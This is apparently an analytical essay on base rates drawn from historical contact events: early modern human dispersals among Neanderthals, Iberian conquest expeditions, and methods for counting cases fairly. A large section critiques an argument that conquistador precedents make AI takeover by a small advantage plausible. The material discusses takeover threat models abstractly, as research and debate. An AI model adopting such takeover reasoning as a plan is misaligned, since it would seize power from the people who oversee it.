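We may have to wait centuries to learn how the contact ends for New Zealand's plants, but we already know how it ended for Neanderthals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* began arriving in numbers. Researchers have modelled this replacement more often than any other in human prehistory, and they usually fit their models to the final arrival. But modern humans may have first entered Neanderthal territory more than 200,000 years ago, and the earlier groups did not last.

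### The earlier arrivals

Neanderthals were in the Balkans by about 300,000 years ago, the approximate age of the teeth described in *New Middle Pleistocene Hominin Dental Remains From Velika Balanica, Serbia* (Radović, Lindal and colleagues, 2025). The earliest possible evidence of modern humans there is a piece of skull from Apidima Cave in Greece, about 210,000 years old. The palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer, quoted by Ashworth in *Oldest evidence of modern humans in western Europe discovered*, thinks it belonged to a modern human, and notes that a Neanderthal skull from the same cave is some 40,000 years younger. If he is right, modern humans reached the area and then disappeared from it, and Neanderthals lived there afterwards. However, no tools were found with the skull, and Hominides' *Il y a 54 000 ans des Homo sapiens en France* describes its attribution to *Homo sapiens* as strongly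 contested.

The Levant has a longer record. Modern humans lived in what is now Israel between about 194,000 and 177,000 years ago, and again around 100,000 years ago at the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh. Neanderthals lived in the same region about 60,000 years ago, and modern humans were back by about 55,000 years ago. The gaps between fossils are so long that nobody can tell whether the two populations lived there at different times or side by side. They may have had children together. *Skhul 1* (Christian, 2025) reports on a new study of a child's bones from Skhul, examining whether the child was a cross between the two.

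The clearest reversal comes from Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter above the Rhône in southern France. *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France* (Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues, 2022) describes nine teeth from at least seven people. A child's milk molar from a layer 56,800 to 51,700 years old had the internal shape of a modern human's, while the teeth that could be identified from the layers above and below it were Neanderthal. The molar's layer also held small, standardised stone points, some only a centimetre long, unlike any of the Neanderthal tools at the site.

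Soot from the roof of Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in France, suggests that modern humans lit their first fire there only a year after the previous Neanderthal fire (Imbler, 2022, *Neanderthals and humans agreed about one thing*). The modern humans stayed about 40 years. Neanderthals then returned and used the shelter for another 12,000 years. *The dentition of a new adult Neanderthal individual from Grotte Mandrin, France* (Fuchs, García-Tabernero and colleagues, 2024) describes the teeth of one of the last of them, nicknamed Thorin, who lived between about 44,500 and 42,250 years ago.

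The case for modern humans rests on one milk tooth, which the team did not sample for DNA because DNA was so poorly preserved in horse fossils from the site. Clive Finlayson of the Gibraltar National Museum, quoted by Bower in *Our species may have reached Europe while Neandertals were there*, objects that a single tooth doesn't prove who made the tools, and that Neanderthals or people of mixed parentage could have made them. The archaeologist William Banks called the evidence "less than convincing" in a news report reproduced by The Modern Antiquarian.

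In reply, Slimak (2023, *The three waves*) points to Ksar Akil in Lebanon, where excavators found the same kinds of points in layers that also held modern human remains. This supports his case, but the published dates for the tools there are thousands of years younger than those for the French ones (Slimak argues that the Lebanese dates are minimum ages). At the few other French sites with such tools, early excavators dug with pickaxes and recovered small collections. The tooth probably belonged to a modern human, but DNA from the tooth or the sediment could still overturn this.

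### Groups without descendants

Ancient DNA gives firmer evidence for the next arrivals. In *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, Prüfer, Posth and colleagues (2021) sequenced the genome of a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia and found no sign that her population contributed to later Europeans or Asians. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) then found her fifth- or sixth-degree relatives among bones from Ranis in Germany. The people at both sites belonged to one population with about 300 breeding members. A separate study had reported traces of her ancestry in two later people from Crimea, but Sümer and colleagues could not reproduce this with better data.

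The modern humans who lived at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria about 44,000 years ago and at Oase in Romania about 40,000 years ago had recent Neanderthal ancestors. The man from Oase got 6% to 9% of his genome from Neanderthals, some of it within the previous six generations. These groups also contributed little or no ancestry to later people.

The genomes allow a rough count that doesn't select on the outcome, because researchers chose the remains for their age. Six sites have yielded genome-wide data from modern humans who lived before 40,000 years ago. Counting Zlatý kůň and Ranis as one population leaves five groups, including one in Siberia and one in China. Only the one in China clearly belongs to the ancestry of a large living population. The sample is tiny, and the five are hardly independent attempts, because they all branched from the same population that had left Africa.

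| Contact | Years ago | What happened later | Provisional outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apidima | 210,000 | Neanderthals lived there 40,000 years later | Newcomer dies out, if the skull is a modern human's |
| Levant | 194,000 to 55,000 | Each population appears more than once | Coexistence or several reversals |
| Mandrin | 54,000 | Neanderthals returned for 12,000 years | Reversal, if the attribution holds |
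| Zlatý kůň and Ranis | 45,000 | No known descendants | Newcomer dies out |
| Bacho Kiro and Oase | 44,000 to 40,000 | Mixed with Neanderthals, left few or no descendants | Newcomer largely dies out |
| Last dispersal | from 42,000 | Neanderthals disappeared | Completed turnover, with some interbreeding |

A model fitted to the last dispersal uses only the bottom row, and in Alexander's list of hominin successors the whole table would be one success. But the dispersals failed in different ways. Neanderthals outlasted the newcomers in the first and third rows, whereas other modern humans probably replaced the groups from Zlatý kůň, Bacho Kiro and Oase. Someone who scores species instead of populations could count the bottom three rows as a single completed replacement.

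### How far to trust the table

Four attempts to radiocarbon-date the Zlatý kůň skull gave ages of about 15,000, 19,000, 27,000 and 34,000 years. Glue made from cattle, used to preserve the skull, had contaminated the samples. Only the DNA showed that the woman had lived at least 45,000 years ago. Under any of the radiocarbon dates, she would not have been counted among the early arrivals.

A count of failed dispersals can also mistakenly include some that never happened. A *Homo sapiens* ankle bone from Grotta del Poggio, a cave in southern Italy, could be mistaken for evidence of an early dispersal because the cave's main deposit is over 130,000 years old. *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio* (2025) dates the bone to the Middle Bronze Age.

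Even good dates are imprecise in the period that matters most. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) explains that between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as it should have, because radiocarbon in the atmosphere surged. It adds that archaeologists will almost never find the first or last member of a population. The date range for the Mandrin tooth spans 5,100 years, though the newcomers stayed for only about 40 years.

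A visit that short usually leaves no identifiable trace. Excavators at Mandrin have recovered nearly 60,000 stone artefacts, but only one human tooth from the newcomers' first stay there. Excavators dug up some of the Ranis bones in the 1930s, about 90 years before anyone sequenced their genomes. The true number of failed arrivals is therefore probably higher than the number in the table, even if one or two of its rows are wrong.

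### A model fitted to the ending

Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, provides an unusually transparent example of how a modeller obtains the winner's advantage. Let *N* be the number of Neanderthals and *C* the number of modern humans:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=N(F-\beta)\qquad\frac{dC}{dt}=C(F-q\beta)$$

Both populations have the same birth rate *F*, which falls as the land fills up. Neanderthals die at the rate β, and modern humans at *q* times that rate. (Flores writes *s* for *q*, but it is not a selection coefficient.) The birth rate cancels out of the ratio between them:

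$$\frac{N}{C}=A_0\,e^{-\beta(1-q)t}$$

Here *A*<sub>0</sub> is the ratio at the start. If *q* is even slightly below 1, the ratio shrinks towards zero. Flores assumes that *q* is below 1, on the grounds that two species in the same niche cannot coexist, so the extinction of Neanderthals follows from the assumption.

To find *q*, Flores took the time to extinction as 1/(β(1 − *q*)), set it to the 5,000 to 10,000 years that the archaeology suggested, and assumed a lifetime of 30 to 40 years. This gives a *q* between 0.992 and 0.997, so modern humans needed a death rate only 0.3% to 0.8% lower. Flores used no observations of how either population lived or died to get that figure. It is also too small, because in the time Flores uses, the ratio of residents to newcomers falls only to 37% of its starting value. Newcomers take about nine times as long to go from 1% of the population to 99%, so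 doing that in 5,000 to 10,000 years would require a death rate about 3% to 7% lower.

If the corrected model starts at Mandrin 54,000 years ago, with newcomers at 1% of the local population, it predicts that the replacement finishes between 49,000 and 44,000 years ago. But Djakovic and colleagues point out that there is no evidence of modern humans in France for 12,000 to 14,000 years after the makers of the small points disappeared.

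More elaborate models can have the same weakness. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) simulated both populations moving across a map as the ice-age climate changed, with evidence-based limits on the key parameters. When he varied those parameters, he got a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* was "considerably more effective" at exploiting scarce food. This fairly tests what the last replacement would have required in this model, but it doesn't independently measure how much better modern humans were at finding food. The extinction itself doesn't establish that they were better either. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) found that small Neanderthal populations could have disappeared even if their abilities had been identical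 to those of modern humans.

### Fitting the whole sequence

A model of the whole sequence has to allow for newcomers failing, which limits how large their advantage can be. Slimak estimates that at least several dozen people settled at Mandrin. Suppose there were 40, and treat each person like one copy of a favoured gene variant in a large population. The fixation formula gives their chance of eventually taking over as about 1 − *e*<sup>−80*s*</sup>, where *s* is their advantage per generation. They would succeed 98% of the time with an advantage of 5%, and about 33% of the time with 0.5%.

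If we fit *s* to one successful group of 40, the estimate has no upper limit, because a larger advantage always makes success more likely. If we add one failed group of the same size, the best estimate drops to about 0.9%, the value at which success and failure are equally likely. These numbers are only illustrative, but an advantage of 3% to 7%, which accounts for the speed of the last replacement, makes the failure at Mandrin surprising. The failure is unsurprising if the advantage is below 1%, but then the last replacement should have been slower than it was.

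Modern humans may have succeeded after earlier dispersals failed because their advantage changed, either through a shift in climate or through better skills, or because they arrived in larger numbers and kept arriving. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, Kolodny and Feldman gave neither species an advantage, and Neanderthals still disappeared in most runs because modern humans kept migrating in. They caution that whether the replacement was fast enough to require selection depends on quantities nobody knows well, such as the number of bands in Europe. According to Archaeology Magazine, their model also required one species to go extinct in every run.

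The conclusion drawn from a model can change when the model has to match a second fact. *Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans* (2011) compares a model in which modern humans had an advantage with one in which they had none. It favours the model without an advantage, which better explains both the Neanderthal DNA in living people and the long time the two populations spent together in the Middle East.

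### Replacement or absorption?

People outside Africa get 2% to 3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. That share is under 5%, so the turnover counts as complete by the standard used for influenza mutations, which treated anything above 95% as fixed. But the two populations also mixed, and people still inherit Neanderthal variants 40,000 years later.

The small percentage of Neanderthal DNA makes full absorption unlikely. If all Neanderthals had joined the newcomers and left as many descendants per head, the newcomers would have had to outnumber them 32 to 49 times over. The original share may have been somewhat higher, because natural selection has since removed some Neanderthal DNA. The Zlatý kůň woman still carried a Neanderthal segment in a part of chromosome 1 where people today have almost none.

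But the 2% to 3% of Neanderthal ancestry is weak evidence of what happened to the Neanderthals of Europe. Sümer and colleagues trace it to a single episode of mixing, 49,000 to 45,000 years ago, in the common ancestors of everyone outside Africa whose genome has been sequenced. Christian (2024), in *Une nouvelle chronologie des hybridations entre Néandertaliens et Homo sapiens*, reports that the episode lasted about 7,000 years. Prüfer and colleagues think it probably happened in the Middle East. Genomes from Oase and Bacho Kiro show later mixing in Europe, but most of that ancestry disappeared along with the mixed groups. Djakovic and colleagues add that none of the few late European Neanderthals sequenced so far has turned out to have a recent modern human ancestor. So the contact that produced today's Neanderthal ancestry looks like partial absorption, and the later contacts in Europe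 look much more like replacement.

Genetic evidence alone cannot always show whether modern humans drove out another population or absorbed it through interbreeding. The Debrief describes a model by Amadei, Lin and Fattorini in which small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal populations and have children with them. Over 10,000 to 30,000 years, this could replace almost all of the Neanderthals' genes without anyone driving the Neanderthals out.

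### Did the failures only delay the outcome?

Even if every row of the table is correct, Neanderthals may still have been certain to lose. In Ashworth's report, Stringer describes repeated attempts to settle Europe, the last of which worked. When a group of newcomers died out, another could come from Africa, but there was no other source of Neanderthals once they were gone. The last dispersal also succeeded everywhere it went, and no other hominin is left. Slimak sees a close technical resemblance between the tools of the first newcomers at Mandrin and those of the modern humans who settled there for good, which would fit repeated attempts by people who shared one tradition.

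If Apidima is a real case, however, about 170,000 years, or some 6,000 generations, passed between the first attempt and the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Sümer and colleagues infer that modern human remains outside Africa from before 50,000 years ago came from populations other than the one that today's non-Africans descend from. The title of a commentary by Banks (2025), *Homo sapiens adapted to diverse habitats before successfully populating Eurasia*, suggests that the later people may also have been better prepared. If so, the last success is evidence about those better-prepared people, and being *Homo sapiens* was not enough on its own to succeed.

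The last dispersal's success everywhere is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it was one expanding population and its successes in different regions were not independent tests. It shows that modern humans could replace Neanderthals under the conditions of 42,000 years ago. Whether they were bound to do so eventually depends on how often new groups would have kept coming and whether their chances were improving. A model fitted only to the last dispersal can't estimate either.

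## How often did expeditions of conquest succeed?

Written records show repeated attempts at conquest far better than bones do, and many records survive from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. These conquests are also the basis of a well-known argument about AI takeover. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three commanders who took large regions with very small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec empire of several million people fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

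Kokotajlo is interested in how modest an advantage Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had. Steel, horses and gunpowder helped, but armoured men could still die, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. He thinks the missing factor was "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the invaders had gained from experience. Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. All three commanders also recruited local allies.

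Kokotajlo concludes that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and quarrels internally. A small AI advantage might therefore be enough for a takeover. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

### The charge of cherry-picking

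Kokotajlo raises this charge himself and rejects it. He argues that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe in one generation can hardly be a coincidence, and that dozens of lesser conquerors followed them. He also denies that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes". He points out that no other empire in the Americas was as large as the two that fell to Cortés and Pizarro, and that the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

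He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. He wanted a third example, predicted that one would exist, and found it. The successful prediction is some evidence, but he was looking for a conqueror who had won, and he could have found one who had lost just as easily.

Pánfilo de Narváez led the Spanish force that Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520. In 1528 he landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico. In 1526, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón had taken some 600 settlers to the Atlantic coast of what is now the United States. He died within months, and about 150 of the settlers got home. Pedro de Mendoza brought more than a thousand people to the Río de la Plata and founded Buenos Aires in 1536, but the Spaniards abandoned it five years later.

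Some of the men who failed had the same experience that Kokotajlo credits for the successes. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In 1539 he took more than 600 men to Florida, over three times Pizarro's force, and wandered for three years before dying near the Mississippi. About half his men survived. Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed with Cortés, failed twice in Yucatán before his son gained a lasting hold there. Cortés himself founded a colony in Baja California in 1535, but the Spaniards abandoned it within two years.

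Even Afonso's record is mixed. His attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan, and merchants could still ship spices to Egypt through the Red Sea. Of the five great ports he attacked, he ended up with Goa, Malacca and Hormuz but failed at Calicut and Aden. He lost Goa and Hormuz soon after first taking them and had to take them again, so only three of his seven attempts on these ports had lasting success.

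### A count of 44 expeditions

A wider count needs a rule. Suppose an expedition counts if a commander serving Spain or Portugal led armed people, between 1492 and 1600, to take and keep inhabited land or a port outside Europe. A return after a withdrawal counts as a new expedition. It succeeds if it gains a base that its side then holds for ten years. Here is how 44 of the better-known expeditions come out:

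| Region | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | Hispaniola 1493, Puerto Rico 1508, Jamaica 1509, Cuba 1511 | None |
| Mexico and Central America | Pedrarias in Panama 1514, Cortés 1519, Alvarado in Guatemala 1524, Guzmán in western Mexico 1529, Montejo's son in Yucatán 1540 | Nicuesa in Panama 1509, Montejo in Yucatán 1527 and 1531 |
| North America | Menéndez in Florida 1565, Oñate in New Mexico 1598 | Ponce de León 1521, Ayllón 1526, Narváez 1528, Cortés in California 1535, de Soto 1539, Coronado 1540, Luna 1559 |
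| South America | Pizarro 1532, Heredia at Cartagena 1533, Jiménez de Quesada in Colombia 1536, Valdivia in Chile 1540, Garay at Buenos Aires 1580 | Ojeda near Cartagena 1509, Almagro in Chile 1535, Mendoza at Buenos Aires 1536 |
| Africa and Asia | Goa (November 1510), Malacca 1511, Azemmour in Morocco 1513, Hormuz 1515, Legazpi in the Philippines 1565, Novais in Angola 1575 | Hormuz 1507, Calicut 1510, Goa (early 1510), Aden 1513, Mamora in Morocco 1515, Villalobos in the Philippines 1542, Barreto in the Zambezi interior 1571, King Sebastian in Morocco 1578, Kandy in Ceylon 1594 |

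Of 44 expeditions of conquest, 22 succeeded. Kokotajlo was therefore wrong to suggest that few failed, but a 50% success rate is still remarkable for small forces far from home, and it supports his view that the invaders had some advantage.

The 50% success rate is rough, because the list covers only well-known expeditions. Failures are probably more likely to be missing than successes, since a colony that lasts leaves archives. We know so much about Narváez's march because one of the four survivors wrote a book about it. Adding a dozen forgotten failures would lower the rate to 39%. Collecting only the failures would be just as misleading. The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists* reviews a book by Simon Park that aims to recast early European exploration as a story of disasters.

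The rule matters more than the missing cases:

| What counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt, if it gained a base that lasted ten years | 22 of 44 | 50% |
| Each attempt, if it also subdued the people it set out to rule | At most 18 of 44 | 41% |
| Each target once, if any attempt on it succeeded | 22 of 29 | 76% |
| Only the two largest American empires | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The second rule removes the expeditions of Valdivia, Menéndez, Novais and Montejo's son, and a strict judge would remove more. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541, but the Mapuche of southern Chile killed him in 1553. They won another major victory in 1598, and by 1604 they had driven the Spaniards out of every mainland town south of the Biobío River. Chile would have counted as a success in 1550, but by 1604 the conquest of the south had clearly been reversed. In Florida, Menéndez held the town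 of St Augustine but little else. *Indios y conquistadores españoles en América del Norte*, a Spanish history of the region, titles its chapter on this period "The illusory victory".

Six expeditions to Florida and the neighbouring coast count as a single success under the third rule. This is the right count for people deciding how much to worry about invaders, because defeating one expedition did not stop the next. A commander deciding whether to sail would instead want the success rate per attempt.

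Kokotajlo's reply to the charge of cherry-picking uses the last rule in the table. The rule is reasonable for someone who cares only about large empires, but it gives a sample of two and leaves out the large states of Africa and Asia. Outside the Americas, 6 of the 15 expeditions succeeded, and all six took ports, coasts or islands. King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco in 1578 and was killed in a battle in which he lost most of his army.

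### Why the same men won and lost

Technology and experience can't fully explain why some expeditions succeeded if the failed ones had them too. Differences between the invaded societies probably explain much of the rest. The Aztec and Inca empires each had subject peoples who wanted to rebel and a ruler whom invaders could seize, whereas Florida and southern Chile had no central government to capture.

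In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall contrasts the Spanish invasions of Guatemala and Yucatán. Pedro de Alvarado entered Guatemala with thousands of allies from central Mexico and exploited the rivalry between two large Maya groups. The Montejos looked for a similar division in Yucatán but had to settle for unreliable alliances with local dynasties, and they never controlled the whole peninsula.

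Local allies also make it harder to say how small the winning force was. By Kokotajlo's figures, the army that made the final assault on the Aztec capital had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. Spaniards were therefore at most about 1% of the army, and the two sides were roughly similar in size. Kokotajlo could fairly answer that winning so many allies was the achievement, but then the case shows a small group taking charge of a rebellion, which requires people who are ready to rebel.

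### The myth of completion

Restall also warns against accepting the conquerors' claims about when they had won. He calls the belief that they finished quickly the myth of completion. Conquistadors paid for their own expeditions under contracts with the Spanish crown and could face prison if they failed, so they had good reason to announce success early. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall writes that they "imbued Conquest chronicles with an air of inevitability".

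Kokotajlo writes that the conquests took "a few years", but in his own timeline Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itza, held out until 1697.

When a commenter made a similar objection, he replied that what matters is when the residents lost their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if full control took another century. That is a better test than the date of the last surrender, but it is hard to apply. The Incas still had a realistic chance in 1536, four years after Pizarro captured their emperor, when Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged them in Cuzco. Restall thinks Manco would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces there without their Andean allies, who numbered under 1,000 at first and over 4,000 later.

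### Disease

In response to the post, Matthew Barnett objected that the conquests succeeded mostly because of disease, which would make them mainly a warning about pandemics. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also devastated the Aztecs before the final siege. Barnett pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had resistance to Old World diseases, and Europeans had little protection from malaria until they had quinine.

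Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even if it had killed 90% of the Americans, the Spaniards would have been outnumbered a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo then said that the death toll at the time was closer to half, and that the Black Death, which was comparable, had not let small bands of adventurers take over European kingdoms.

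The order of events weakens Kokotajlo's further claim that Cortés had got most of the way to victory before smallpox reached the Aztecs. When the epidemic struck the capital, Cortés already had his most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, but the city's inhabitants had driven him out and inflicted heavy losses. He took the city only after the epidemic. The Mexican case therefore can't show that he would have won without smallpox, though it doesn't prove that smallpox was decisive.

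He had a neater reply about Africa. If disease kept Europeans out, their failure there is little evidence about whether technology and cunning are enough where disease is not a problem. That defends his explanation well, but the failures still belong in the base rate, including Francisco Barreto's march up the Zambezi, which failed largely because of disease.

Kokotajlo at first responded to the criticism by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later dropped this limit after reading "three giant history books". One of the books he named appears to be W. H. Prescott's history of the two conquests, written in the 1840s, long before historians such as Restall questioned the chronicles. His further reading may well have been accurate about disease, but it's weak evidence that the conquests were as quick and complete as the chronicles claim.

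### Which countries did Europeans colonise?

*Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) helps with the dispute about disease, though it was written for a different purpose. It covers 111 present-day countries outside Europe and finds that western European powers colonised 92 of them (83%) at some time between 1462 and 1945. It dates each colony from the first year in which a European power effectively ruled at least a fifth of the country's present territory.

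The dates look very different in the Americas and elsewhere:

| | Countries in the sample | Colonised by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 25 | 22 |
| Everywhere else | 86 | 2 |

The two exceptions are the Philippines and Cape Verde, which was uninhabited until the Portuguese came. India's date is 1765, 255 years after Afonso took Goa, and Malaysia's is 1874, 363 years after he took Malacca. So Afonso's campaign, one of Kokotajlo's three examples of conquest, doesn't count as one on this measure.

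The contrast between the Americas and the rest of the world fits Barnett's view, but it could also be explained by a large gap in technology. Ertan and colleagues think the Incas and Aztecs were easy to dominate because they lacked steel weapons and other key technologies, which contradicts the claim that the invaders' advantage was modest. On the index they used to measure technology in 1500, which runs from 0 to 1, countries colonised before 1842 averaged 0.23, those colonised later 0.41, and those never colonised 0.64. Places better suited to malaria were colonised later, but malaria had no clear effect on whether they were colonised. The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), again found that places with older states and better technology were less likely to be colonised.

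The study records one outcome per country, however many attempts it took, so the 83% is not a success rate for expeditions. The date for the United States is 1650, so the earlier failures of Narváez, Ayllón and de Soto are not counted. The study also stops before decolonisation, which reversed many of these outcomes. The 83% is still a sound measure of how often a place ended up under European rule within five centuries, and it is close to the 76% for the 44 expeditions when each target counts once.

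### Unequal wars since 1800

Political scientists have also counted how often the stronger side wins. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked at wars in which one side had at least five times the power of the other. He measured power as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have other commitments. Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title extends the count to 200 wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the stronger side won 71.5%. Its success rate fell steadily:

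| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

These add up to 198 wars. The other two are the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which were recent when the book came out in 2005. The overall figure of 71.5% is correct only if Arreguín-Toft counted both as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, so he counted at least one victory too early, as the conquistadors did in their reports.

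This record supports Kokotajlo's point that numbers on paper are clearly a poor guide to who wins, but we can't infer from it how often a small force conquers a large one. Arreguín-Toft assumes that the stronger side attacked, and identifies only eleven wars that the weaker side started. When the weaker side won one of the others, it usually did so by surviving until its opponent gave up, as North Vietnam did against the United States. If the stronger side is usually the newcomer, most of these upsets are cases of residents holding out against an invader.

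### Does a possibility need a base rate?

Kokotajlo's best defence is that he claimed only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule like that, however many expeditions failed in Florida. Pizarro's conquest is a good counterexample even after allowing for smallpox, civil war and Andean allies, because his 168 men clearly did not start with more power than the Inca empire.

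But the failures matter for the post's conclusion that takeover by a small AI in "mildly favorable circumstances" isn't as implausible as people sometimes think. That is a claim about probability, and how far to revise an estimate depends on how often such attempts work. Without the failures, we also can't tell which circumstances were favourable. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had technology, experience and allies when they won with small forces, but de Soto also had better weapons and experience of conquest, and he lost.

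A supporter could drop those further claims and argue only that such conquests are possible, a claim that no number of failures can weaken. One conquest would have been enough to show this, so the other two that Kokotajlo found should add no weight.

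## How should contact events be counted to give a fair base rate?

To estimate how likely an event is, rather than just show that it can happen, a forecaster has to decide which contacts to count. Different counting rules gave success rates from 41% to 76% for the same 44 expeditions of conquest. Researchers in political science, medicine and ecology have faced most of the same problems, and many of their solutions apply here.

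### Choosing cases before looking at the ending

A rule for including cases should use only facts that were available before anyone knew the outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. One of her examples is the sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which argued that foreign pressure had contributed to virtually every revolutionary crisis. Skocpol checked other steps of her argument against countries that had no revolution, but she did not check the claim about foreign pressure this way.

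Geddes started from foreign threats instead of revolutions. She took nine Latin American countries with the kinds of landowners and villages that Skocpol's theory requires, and looked for lost wars that had ended in invasion or loss of territory. She found eight such defeats, and only Bolivia's in 1935 led to a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, since her countries were not a random sample and her measure of threat was crude. But although all three of Skocpol's revolutions followed foreign threats, a forecaster looking at a defeated country needs to know how often defeats lead to revolution, which in Geddes's sample was one time in eight.

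A rule for choosing cases can select on the outcome even when the outcome isn't part of the rule. Specialists on East Asia had concluded that repressing workers speeds up economic growth. Geddes found that repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but only 7% across the developing world, where the relationship was slightly negative. East Asia had grown unusually fast, so choosing countries by region came close to choosing them by growth. Similarly, a list of Spanish and Portuguese expeditions to places where people speak those languages today would leave out the failed expeditions to Aden, Kandy and Morocco.

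It is legitimate to select newcomers for an advantage they had before contact. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain that a researcher can sample within categories of an explanatory variable (a trait that might affect the outcome) and then use the same statistical model as for a random sample. A count restricted to newcomers with better weapons is therefore fair, as long as the forecaster applies it only to such newcomers. In Alexander's dozen hominins, the forecaster can select species for being more intelligent but not for being successors, because a species becomes a successor only by outlasting its predecessor.

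However, the advantage has to be visible beforehand. A historian who rates a commander's diplomacy by how well it worked reintroduces the selection bias, because the rating depends on the outcome. The safest lists are ones drawn up before the event. The Spanish crown signed contracts with conquistadors before they sailed, so a list of those contracts would include men who failed and were forgotten.

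### One attempt or twenty

Suppose an invader has a 10% chance of success each time and tries 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. The base rate therefore depends on the unit counted, so a forecaster has to choose one (an expedition, a campaign, a species or a region) and use it for both successes and failures.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose half of all targets are impossible to take, and each attempt on the other half has a 20% chance of success. A first attempt on a random target has a 10% chance, but after 20 attempts on each target, only 49% of them have fallen. A long run of failures then suggests that the target is one of the impossible ones. Later attempts can also have better odds than the first, because the invader may have learned the coast, found allies or left a disease behind.

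Averaging invaders' success rates across targets is a subtler mistake. If invaders keep trying until they win, with a 10% chance each time, their success rate is 100% against a target that fell on the first attempt and 10% against one that fell on the tenth. Across many targets, these rates average about 26%. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives the correct 10%.

Related cases also carry less information than they appear to. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

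$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 expeditions in eight groups of five are worth about 13. For a success rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from about 15 percentage points to about 27.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, show that ignoring such links can produce many false findings. They simulated data for 236 nations in which neighbours resembled each other but the two traits had no effect on each other. A standard analysis should find a false relationship 5% of the time, but it found one up to 77% of the time when neighbours were very similar. They also repeated 12 published analyses with controls for distance and shared ancestry, and half of the results became compatible with no relationship. Their tests concern correlations, but the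 same links also make a base rate look more precise than it is, as when the local victories of the last *Homo sapiens* dispersal are counted as independent events.

Some base rates are per year rather than per contact. Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, found 11 wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which is about 2% per year. He notes that years may be the wrong unit, because the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the 19 centuries before. If catastrophes came at a constant rate per doubling, there would be far more per decade now than in the past. Steinhardt doesn't see this in the data so far, though he would like a more careful analysis.

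### Who is in control afterwards

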